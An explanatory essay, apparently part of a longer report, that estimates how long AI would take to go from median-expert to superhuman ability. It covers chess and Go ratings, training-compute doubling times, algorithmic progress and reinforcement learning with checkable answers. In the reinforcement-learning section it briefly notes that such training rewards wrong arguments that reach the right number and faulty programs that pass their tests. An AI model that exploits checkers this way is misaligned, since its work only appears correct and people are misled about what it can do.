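In Go, estimates of how much compute separates expert from superhuman play vary widely by method. Thompson and colleagues find a gain of 246 rating points per tenfold increase in computing power, almost the same as in chess, but computing power explains only 49% of the variation. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, looks at a single training run of AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Between hours 15 and 40, its rating rose from about 2400, roughly the level of the thousandth-best player, to 4000, somewhat above the best. That is less than a threefold increase in compute, or about 1.4 doublings, while Thompson and colleagues' slope implies about 22 doublings for the same 1,600 points.

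A single run exaggerates the speed of progress. Greenblatt notes that AlphaGo Zero's final version used a larger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach both levels, and that the original AlphaGo probably moved through the human range more slowly. The two rating scales may also differ. Even so, these problems don't easily explain such a large contrast with the historical slope. A developer with a good method and enough hardware can take a system from expert to superhuman in days, while the historical slope includes decades of work on methods that scaled badly. The premise that the width of the range is roughly stable therefore holds, at best, within a given family of methods.

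### Whether the human range is narrow or wide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. Scott Alexander explains the argument in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). Human brains are almost identical compared with the brains of other animals, and evolution took far longer to get from mice to chimpanzees than to produce the differences among humans. On this view, the distance from an ordinary person to Einstein is much smaller than the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee, though people tend to picture the two as about equal. An AI that has reached the level of an ordinary person would then be close to Einstein's level, and might reach it a day later.

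By contrast, Katja Grace's records of games show that chess programs took decades to go from poor players to the best, and backgammon programs about two decades. She argues that general ability would cross the human range no faster if it consisted of many such skills, each crossing it at a different time. AI Impacts adds that ability varies widely even among people who practise the same field. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the participants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

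The similarity of human brains is weaker evidence than it seems. Harmful mutations enter the population in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if the brain were very hard to improve. AI Impacts points out that breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. The best runners are much faster than mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly the same design.

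Alexander found Grace's data convincing but still wondered how the human range could be so large compared with the distance from a mouse to a person. One difficulty is that such comparisons depend on the scale used. The encephalisation quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold versus threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 versus 2).

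Much of this dispute concerns people below the median expert, whose skill doesn't affect how long AI takes to go from expert-level to superhuman. The distance from expert to champion could still be short even if Grace is right that beginners are far below champions. In chess, a strong master is 600 rating points below Kasparov, which is less than a third of the distance from a beginner to Kasparov.

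Training explains much of the rest. Most people play chess badly because they have never studied it, and the range of skill would shrink if everyone had the same training. AI Impacts suggests that AI may cross the range of general intelligence differently because training has less effect there. A commenter in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* likewise thinks that training and specialisation explain more of the gap between the best and the mediocre than innate ability does. Starting the interval at the median expert removes part of this effect, since every professional has trained for years. But the best specialists may still have learned far more than the median expert, and a model trained on nearly everything published in the field could easily acquire some of that advantage.

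The strongest argument for a narrow range in terms of compute comes from brain size. Grace calculates that doubling the size of a human brain would increase it by about seven standard deviations. Brain size correlates at about one-third with intelligence, which suggests a gain of roughly two standard deviations in intelligence and perhaps 300 Elo points in chess. If AI improved with compute at that rate, two doublings would take it from a strong master to Kasparov's level. But the calculation extends a correlation among ordinary people to a brain twice the normal size, and Grace calls each of its steps problematic.

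### Estimates for modern AI

Mathematicians and programmers have no Elo ratings, so estimates of the distance from expert to superhuman performance in their work use the spread of human ability instead. Greenblatt guesses that once AI can fully automate AI research, a tenfold increase in effective compute would allow three times as many copies of the AI, each 1.25 times as fast and better by about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession. He describes the error bars as huge.

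He based this partly on the progress of earlier models. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored about one standard deviation higher on exams. The gain ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a university admission test, to 1.9 on AP calculus. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each beat the one before by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and on the AIME, a mathematics contest. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks it plausible that compute grew by a similar factor from o1-preview to o1.

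These results suggest that performance rises by about one standard deviation per order of magnitude of compute. The figure for chess is similar. Thompson and colleagues' 242 points are about 0.8 standard deviations if, as Grace estimates, a standard deviation among players is about 300 points. But people who sit university entrance exams are a much broader group than professionals, so a standard deviation on these exams may not equal one among working mathematicians or engineers.

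The width of the range also depends on the distance from the median expert to the best. Greenblatt imagines a field of two million people. He places the median employee of an AI company 1.5 standard deviations above the field's median and the best few researchers there 4.5 above it, a gap of three. At 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude of effective compute, that gap is 2.5 orders of magnitude, or 8.3 doublings.

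The employees of a leading AI company are well above the median professional, however. Counting from the middle of the field, the best of two million people is about five standard deviations up, which makes the range much wider:

| Gain per tenfold increase in effective compute | Median employee to best few at the company | Median professional to best in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations | 8.3 doublings | 14 doublings |
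| 1 standard deviation | 10 doublings | 17 doublings |
| 3–6 standard deviations, from brain size | 1.7–3.3 doublings | 2.8–5.5 doublings |

Greenblatt gives the brain-size estimates little weight, though they raise his overall guess. He also thinks standard deviations may overstate the speed of progress near the top of the human range. As an alternative, he suggests that each order of magnitude improves an AI's rank in the profession twentyfold, for example from 2,000th to 100th. In his imagined field, the median employee ranks about 134,000th and the best few researchers about seventh, so the gap would be 3.3 orders of magnitude, or 11 doublings.

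Error rates provide another way to estimate the width, without any assumption about the spread of human ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives how a language model's mistakes should decline as training compute grows. If a task takes many steps and a mistake at any of them spoils the answer, halving an already low error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, or 6.5 doublings. The width would therefore be 6.5 doublings if superhuman means making half as many mistakes as the median expert, and 2.7 if it means making a quarter fewer.

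This calculation assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent and that methods stay the same. It also applies only to tasks that the model already performs well. A model that halves its errors on routine proofs may still be unable to prove theorems that the best specialist can, so the calculation describes reliability better than the ability to solve hard problems.

Estimates of the gap in strength between the median professional and the best mostly lie between 8 and 17 doublings of effective compute, based on chess with a fixed program and on Greenblatt's figures for past models. This agreement only roughly supports using chess as a guide, because Greenblatt's figures depend heavily on where he places the median and the best researchers. Nobody has yet measured the gap directly in mathematics or software engineering by tracking one kind of model from the median professional's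 level to the best professional's on a fixed set of tasks.

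## How the growth rate of compute sets the length of the interval

If superhuman performance takes 8 to 17 more doublings of compute than matching the median professional, the length of the interval depends on how long each doubling takes. Training compute now doubles about five times as fast as computing power did in chess, so the same number of doublings takes about a fifth of the time.

### The formula and some worked values

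Call the range width W, counted in doublings, and the doubling time d. If growth is steady, compute multiplies by 2^(t/d) in t years. AI goes from median expert to superhuman when compute has multiplied by 2^W, which happens when t/d equals W. The interval T is therefore the width times the doubling time:

T = W × d

Researchers often report growth as a factor g per year, which makes the doubling time 1 / log₂ g years. The computing power of chess programs grew by 38% a year, so g was 1.38 and the doubling time was 2.15 years. Fivefold growth a year gives a doubling time of 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

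The table shows the formula's results for 8.2 doublings, which is the distance from a strong master to Kasparov on the historical chess record, and for half and twice that distance.

| Growth in compute | Doubling time | 4.1 doublings | 8.2 doublings | 16.4 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% a year (chess) | 2.15 years | 8.8 years | 17.6 years | 35 years |
| Fourfold a year | 6 months | 2.1 years | 4.1 years | 8.2 years |
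| Fivefold a year | 5.2 months | 1.8 years | 3.5 years | 7.1 years |
| 11.5-fold a year | 3.4 months | 1.2 years | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |

The interval's length is its width, measured in doublings of compute, multiplied by the doubling time, so halving either one shortens the interval equally. The doubling time has fallen by a factor of five between chess and today, which explains the contrast between them. For forecasts now, the width matters more because it is much less certain. Epoch AI puts growth in training compute between fourfold and sixfold a year with 90% confidence, so 8.2 doublings would take 3.2 to 4.1 years. At fivefold growth, widths of 8 to 17 doublings would take 3.4 to 7.3 years, or less once algorithmic progress is included. At the same rate, the two conflicting estimates for Go, 1.4 and 22 doublings, would take seven months and nine and a half years.

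The formula fits the chess record only roughly. It gives 62 years for the whole distance from Bernstein's program in 1957 to Rybka in 2006, which actually took 49. The error is this large even though chess is the best-documented case and the width and the growth rate come from the same set of programs.

### How to estimate a model's training compute

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from 2018, uses two methods and applies both to AlexNet, a network that classified ImageNet photographs in 2012:

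- *Counting operations.* AlexNet's developers ran 1.2 million images through the network 90 times. Each image took 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, or 1.5 billion operations, and learning from the result tripled the work. The total is just under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
- *Hardware and running time.* The developers used two graphics chips for five to six days. Each chip could do at most 1.58 trillion operations a second, and OpenAI assumed that it achieved a third of that. The total is again about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

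The first method also works for language models. Each parameter (a number that training adjusts) is used in about one multiplication and one addition for each token (a fragment of text). As before, learning triples the work, so training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

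OpenAI aimed for compute estimates within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size matter when comparing two models but have little effect on a long trend. According to Epoch AI, compute for the largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. That is about 13 doublings, and a factor-of-two error is equivalent to one doubling.

When a developer reveals neither the hardware nor the size of the model, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is about six months of growth at the current pace. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because extra inference compute also raises their scores. If researchers infer a model's compute from its scores, they also can't use that model as evidence that compute raises scores, because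 the argument would be circular.

### How the measured doubling time has changed

OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. In a later addendum on older systems, OpenAI found a doubling time of about two years between 1959 and 2012, close to Moore's law.

The 3.4-month doubling time came from only 15 systems, and growth at that pace didn't last. Alex Lyzhov calculated in 2021 that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. He concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years.

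*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for the disagreement, based on data from 123 systems. The compute used to train most systems doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. But from late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, large companies trained some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. Compute for these very large models doubled only every 9.9 months. At that rate, 8.2 doublings would take 6.8 years.

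OpenAI had fitted one trend from the ordinary systems of 2012 to the very large ones of 2017, so the jump in size looked like faster growth. Lyzhov had compared two very large models, so that comparison did not include the jump. This explanation is plausible, but Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the very large models by eye and chose a numerical threshold afterwards. They also warn that the slower growth might be noise, since they had data on few of these models.

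Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as much data and recommended a figure of four- to fivefold growth a year. The result depended on which models it counted:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Years for 8.2 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest at any time, including two AlphaGo versions | Since 2018 | 3.3× | 7.0 months | 4.8 |
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months | 4.0 |
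| Ten largest at any time, without those versions | Since 2018 | 4.2× | 5.8 months | 4.0 |
| Ten largest language models at any time | Since mid-2020 | 5.0× | 5.2 months | 3.5 |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months | 3.4 |
| All notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months | 2.5 |

The two AlphaGo versions used far more compute than other systems of their time, so including them makes later growth look slower. The compute used for language models grew much faster than that of other systems because it started small, and it caught up with that of the largest AI systems around 2020. A field that starts far behind can increase its compute faster than the frontier because it can use hardware that already exists, but only until it catches up.

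Epoch AI checked its figure by extrapolating from GPT-3 at four- and fivefold growth a year. The extrapolation gave 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's separate estimates for the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, fall within their respective ranges. The newest estimate of the doubling time, from Epoch AI's November 2026 update, is 5.2 months, the same as its 2024 figure for the largest language models.

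Training compute grows much faster than compute did in chess, mainly because companies buy more chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI finds that since 2018, the number of chips in a training run has grown by 69% a year, the length of the run by 53% and the speed of each chip by 41%. The growth in chip speed is close to the 38% a year in chess. With faster chips alone, 8.2 doublings would still take more than 16 years.

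### GPT-5 and the missing estimates for 2026

These trends follow the models that use the most compute, which aren't always the best ones. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern.

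Epoch AI attributes this to a change in methods. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. New post-training methods then made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. A model that once cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train might now cost $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks competition left it too little time to run the necessary experiments.

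The comparison covers only each model's final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 may therefore have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though it took less to train.

GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant a 56-fold increase. At that slower rate, compute took more than a year and a half to double, not much less than in chess. The formula would then give at least 13 years for 8.2 doublings, yet AI won its gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad during this period, so total training compute was a poor guide to how fast the best models were improving.

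Post-training compute grew much faster, by one estimate tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months, while total training compute would only have doubled. At that pace, 8.2 doublings of post-training compute take ten months. Nobody has shown that this many doublings would be enough to go from median expert to superhuman. Epoch AI expected such fast growth to last little more than a year, because post-training would soon make up a large part of total training compute.

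Epoch AI also predicted that OpenAI would use more compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5. This seems to have happened. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called Astra's training run its largest ever, with more than 100,000 graphics chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation.

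Neither article gives the length of the run, so the hardware method yields only a rough range. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 100,000 of them averaged a third of that speed, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and 1.3 × 10²⁷ in 180. Less precise arithmetic could double both figures. xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and released it in July 2025. Fivefold annual growth from there would reach about 3 × 10²⁷ by Astra's release in September 2026. Astra may therefore be below the trend, although a 180-day run with less precise arithmetic would come close to it.

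No better estimate of training compute appears to be public for Astra or the other closed frontier models of 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The ten newest items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, dated early November to 3 December 2026, include no estimate of a particular model's training compute. Outsiders therefore can't check whether compute for the leading models still doubled every 5.2 months in 2026.

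The computing power of whole companies is a possible substitute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total grew about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, doubling about every six months. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that a Microsoft data centre could do about 70 training runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. A single model trained with all this capacity in that time would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But companies also need their chips for experiments and for serving customers, so these figures only suggest what they could have trained.

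### If each doubling buys less

The formula treats every doubling between median expert and superhuman as equally useful. On the historical chess line, each one adds about 73 of the 600 rating points between a strong master and Kasparov. The interval is longer if doublings near the top buy only half as much:

| Part of the range with half the gain | Doublings needed | Years at chess's pace | Years at fivefold growth |
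|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 17.6 | 3.5 |
| Last 150 points | 10.3 | 22 | 4.4 |
| Last 300 points | 12.3 | 26 | 5.3 |
| All 600 points | 16.4 | 35 | 7.1 |

If the gain per doubling halves once, at the halfway point, the interval grows by 50%. If the gain instead keeps halving with every doubling from that point on, successive doublings would add 36 points, 18, 9 and so on, at most 73 in total. The program would level off at a rating of about 2620, more than 200 points below Kasparov, however much compute it had.

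Chess programs showed no such plateau, since their ratings rose in a fairly straight line through Kasparov's level. For language models, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At fivefold annual growth in compute, these rates are about 6 and 2.6 points per doubling. Gains per doubling thus increased when developers changed their methods, but the index isn't calibrated to human professionals, so it can't show whether gains shrink between the median expert and the best.

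Some abilities may not improve with compute at all until a new method arrives. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that once performance on a task starts to improve with scale, it usually keeps improving predictably. Its example of a task that had not yet shown much improvement was proving a substantial new theorem without human help. A forecaster could not have used the formula for that task, because there was no measured gain per doubling. Models have since begun to solve open problems, but no one could have predicted when they would start from the growth of compute alone.

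### If growth or the starting point changes

If the doubling time changes before AI becomes superhuman, the forecaster has to add up the doublings year by year until they reach the range width. Suppose someone in 2005 had forecast how long 8.2 doublings of training compute would take. Using the 21.3-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues give for the years before 2010, they would have predicted 14.6 years. But compute began to double every 5.7 months around 2010, so the 8.2 doublings took about 7.6 years.

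A slowdown lengthens the interval. If the doubling time stayed at 5.2 months for two years and then rose to a year, 8.2 doublings would take 5.6 years instead of 3.5. Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027 if developers stop lengthening their training runs. Changes in growth are more likely to affect a wide range than a narrow one, because a wide range takes longer to cross. At today's pace, 16.4 doublings take about seven years, roughly the time since 2020.

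The starting point in chess may also be a poor guide to mathematics or coding. If the median chess professional had a rating of 2500 instead of 2250, the width would be 4.8 doublings and the interval would be 2.1 years at fivefold growth. The interval would be longer in a field where the best specialists are further ahead of the median expert than they are in chess.

Absolute amounts of compute also differ, because an interval of 8.2 doublings multiplies the starting amount by about 300. In chess, by 1997 Deep Blue had exceeded the amount required. If AI reached the level of the median mathematician with a model trained on as much compute as Grok 4, the same increase would require 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, far more than anyone has used.

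The 8.2 doublings also reflect decades of improvement in chess programs. If compute now doubles five times as fast but methods improve no faster than they did in chess, methods will improve less during each doubling, and AI will need more doublings. The 12 or so doublings that Hippke found for a fixed program would take 5.2 years if compute grew fivefold a year.

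## How much of the progress comes from compute

Growth in training compute and better algorithms both contribute to AI progress. The more algorithms contribute, the sooner AI could go from expert-level to superhuman, and the less slower compute growth would delay that transition.

### A formula with two rates

Both sources add doublings of effective compute. If training compute grows by c doublings a year and algorithmic progress adds another a doublings, AI crosses a range of W doublings in T years:

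T = W / (c + a)

80,000 Hours' figures have training compute growing fourfold a year (two doublings) and algorithms improving threefold (about 1.6 doublings). At those rates, crossing a range of 8.2 doublings takes 2.3 years, compared with 4.1 years from compute alone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year (3.3 doublings), which gives 2.5 years for the same range.

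If compute grew half as fast, at one doubling a year, the interval would lengthen by only about 40%, from 2.3 years to 3.2, because algorithms would still add 1.6 doublings a year.

These intervals are probably too short, because the 8.2 doublings already include some gains from better chess programs. With about 12 doublings, the figure for a fixed chess program, the interval is 3.3 years. With 17 doublings, near the top of the estimates for modern AI, it is 4.7 years.

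### When better methods need more compute

The formula treats the two rates as independent, but developers test new methods by training models, which takes compute, and small tests can mislead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

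If algorithmic progress depends on growing compute for experiments, a slowdown in compute reduces both rates. The table shows the interval in years for 8.2 doublings, starting from two doublings a year from compute and 1.6 from algorithms:

| Share of algorithmic progress that depends on compute growth | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves | Compute growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
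| Half | 2.3 | 3.7 | 10 |
| All | 2.3 | 4.6 | Never |

The choice between these rows matters only if the pace of compute growth changes, so data from past years of steady growth can't easily show which row is right.

Some methods also help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network for processing text. In small experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the two trends to 10²³ FLOP gives a more than 20,000-fold gain. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but its advantage kept growing because developers trained larger models. A researcher who measured only the falling compute requirement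 would therefore see steady algorithmic progress even if nobody had invented anything new.

The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the largest gain is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme theoretical case to show what would follow if the pattern held. In that model, better algorithms raise capability only while developers have enough training compute to use them. If compute stops growing, progress continues for a while and then ends, however good the algorithms become.

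Progress seems unlikely to depend entirely on compute, though. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that need scale. Better data could include carefully filtered text, problems written by specialists, and material that other models generate.

### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

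Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted the next piece of text on standard datasets, and started from a known formula for its average error, or loss:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then let the effective values of N and D grow each year even if the actual values stayed the same, and used the growth rate that best fitted the data as their measure of algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The usual figure of about threefold a year comes from this estimate.

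Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about sixfold. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which each model has a capability C. They then related C to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and b rises as methods improve. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each family share a training method but differ in compute. k averaged 0.168 across the three families. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which adds as much capability as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

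The estimate of k is the least certain part, because each family had only four models. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies fourfold progress a year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies twentyfold. The less of the past gains we attribute to compute, the more we have to attribute to algorithms. The full range of estimates runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used a much larger sample of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. It separated the effects of compute, release date and developer on scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Methods available to the whole field reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a factor of roughly 3.5 per year. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the factor was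 11, or a little over four per year.

These studies measure different things. How well a model predicts ordinary text is weak evidence of how well it reasons, and developers can raise benchmark scores more than ability by training models specifically for the benchmarks. Ho and Besiroglu's team also left out post-training, and all three studies have little data on post-training compute. How much of the progress came from compute and how much from algorithms is also uncertain, because developers usually adopted new methods and larger models at the same time.

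Epoch AI estimates that progress is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows the interval in years at each rate if compute grows fourfold a year:

| Algorithmic progress per year | 8.2 doublings | 12 doublings | 17 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Twofold | 2.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Threefold | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
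| Sixfold | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Tenfold | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Fiftyfold | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The difference between threefold and tenfold progress shortens the interval by only a third, because the formula counts doublings.

Faster algorithmic progress doesn't always shorten the interval. Greenblatt estimated the width of the range from expert-level to superhuman using how much past models improved per tenfold increase in effective compute. If algorithms improved faster than he assumed, each doubling of effective compute improved those models less, so the range is wider. But effective compute also grows faster, and the two corrections roughly cancel. The rate of algorithmic progress matters more for widths estimated from chess, which don't depend on any assumption about language models.

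The share of progress that comes from compute also matters for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

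### Catching up and moving ahead

Much higher estimates come from measuring how fast developers catch up with earlier models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of about a dozen score levels, it identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, then fits a line to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights the author chose was about 60-fold.

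The results for single levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, some based on only two or three models. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% confidence interval of 2 to 200. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the sixfold estimate, objected that the high figures came from two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author reran the analysis without them, and the median stayed at 16 while the average fell to 44. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained to do well on benchmarks. He agreed that threefold was too low for catching up.

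Catching up to the best model is easier than improving on it because developers can use the best model to train their own. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. But developers don't learn how to build a better model with 10²⁵ FLOP by distilling one that was trained with the same amount.

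The catch-up rate describes how soon other developers could match the first superhuman system. It doesn't belong in the formula, because an AI that is about to become superhuman has no superhuman model to imitate. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 for algorithmic progress, but the 60 is a catch-up rate, unlike the 3.

### A training step with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a problem might be to find how many positive whole numbers divide 360, and the training program has the answer, 24. In a common version of the method, one step works as follows:

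1. The model writes 16 separate solutions. It chooses each token partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with 24. If four are correct, they get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0.
3. The program subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each. Correct solutions now have a value of +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct solutions slightly more likely and those in the wrong ones slightly less likely.

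Perhaps the correct solutions factored 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5 and multiplied 4 × 3 × 2, while the wrong ones listed its divisors and missed some. After many such problems, the model will factor more often, although nobody programmed it to. This kind of training doesn't require human solutions, so it can in principle lead to methods that no human has used.

For a coding problem, the checker runs the model's program on a set of tests and rewards the model if every test passes. For a formal proof, the proof language itself is the checker.

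If all 16 solutions are correct, or all are wrong, every value in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing. Problems therefore have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails but easy enough that it sometimes succeeds. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly finds that a model learns most when the ratio of its compute budget to the task's difficulty is intermediate. This is a problem for research mathematics, where a model may fail a thousand times in a row and learn nothing from it.

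The training also rewards wrong arguments that reach the right number and faulty programs that pass their tests. *ScaleBox* (2026), a paper on checking code, argues that the accuracy of the checker strictly limits what the method can achieve. It also notes a continuing dispute about whether such training gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

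A developer can also improve a trained model's answers by using more inference compute, for example by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. A reasoning model might write tens of thousands of tokens in which it tries an approach, finds an error and starts again. Generating thirty times as many tokens takes at least thirty times as much compute.

Developers can also use more compute to run the model many times on the same problem, which helps if it doesn't fail in the same way every time. A computer can check formal proofs, so it can find a correct one among thousands of failures. Without a reliable checker, the developer might choose the most common answer, but this fails whenever the model makes one mistake more often than it gets the right answer. Repeated attempts therefore help most with problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as many are in mathematics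 and coding.

Inference compute can make AI superhuman at a task before the AI is cost-competitive with human experts. If a solution takes 3,000 attempts, the AI may find it within the time limit but cost more than a mathematician's salary for the same work.

### Ord's estimate of the gains from reinforcement learning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning makes poor use of extra compute. He used OpenAI's published charts of its o1 model's scores on AIME, a mathematics contest. Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. Results for o3 looked similar, with a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

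On a logarithmic scale, performance rises half as steeply with reinforcement learning compute as with inference compute, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore improves performance about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute, since the square root of ten is 3.2. Ord thinks one reason is that the model receives only one reward for a long solution, which gives it much less to learn from per operation than predicting text does.

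Early progress added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises total training compute from 2 to 11 times the pre-training amount. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, and nobody could afford another increase of that size.

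He also calculated that reinforcement learning compute would have to increase a millionfold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. On that basis, each doubling of pre-training compute is worth three doublings of reinforcement learning compute. If developers spent all their additional compute on reinforcement learning and methods stayed the same, 8.2 doublings would become about 25, which would take more than 12 years at two doublings a year.

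The evidence for these exchange rates is thin. OpenAI's charts for o1 cover one type of contest and have no numbers on the compute axis, so Ord had to infer the scale. The slope can also change with the training method. Epoch AI cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms produced steeper improvement.

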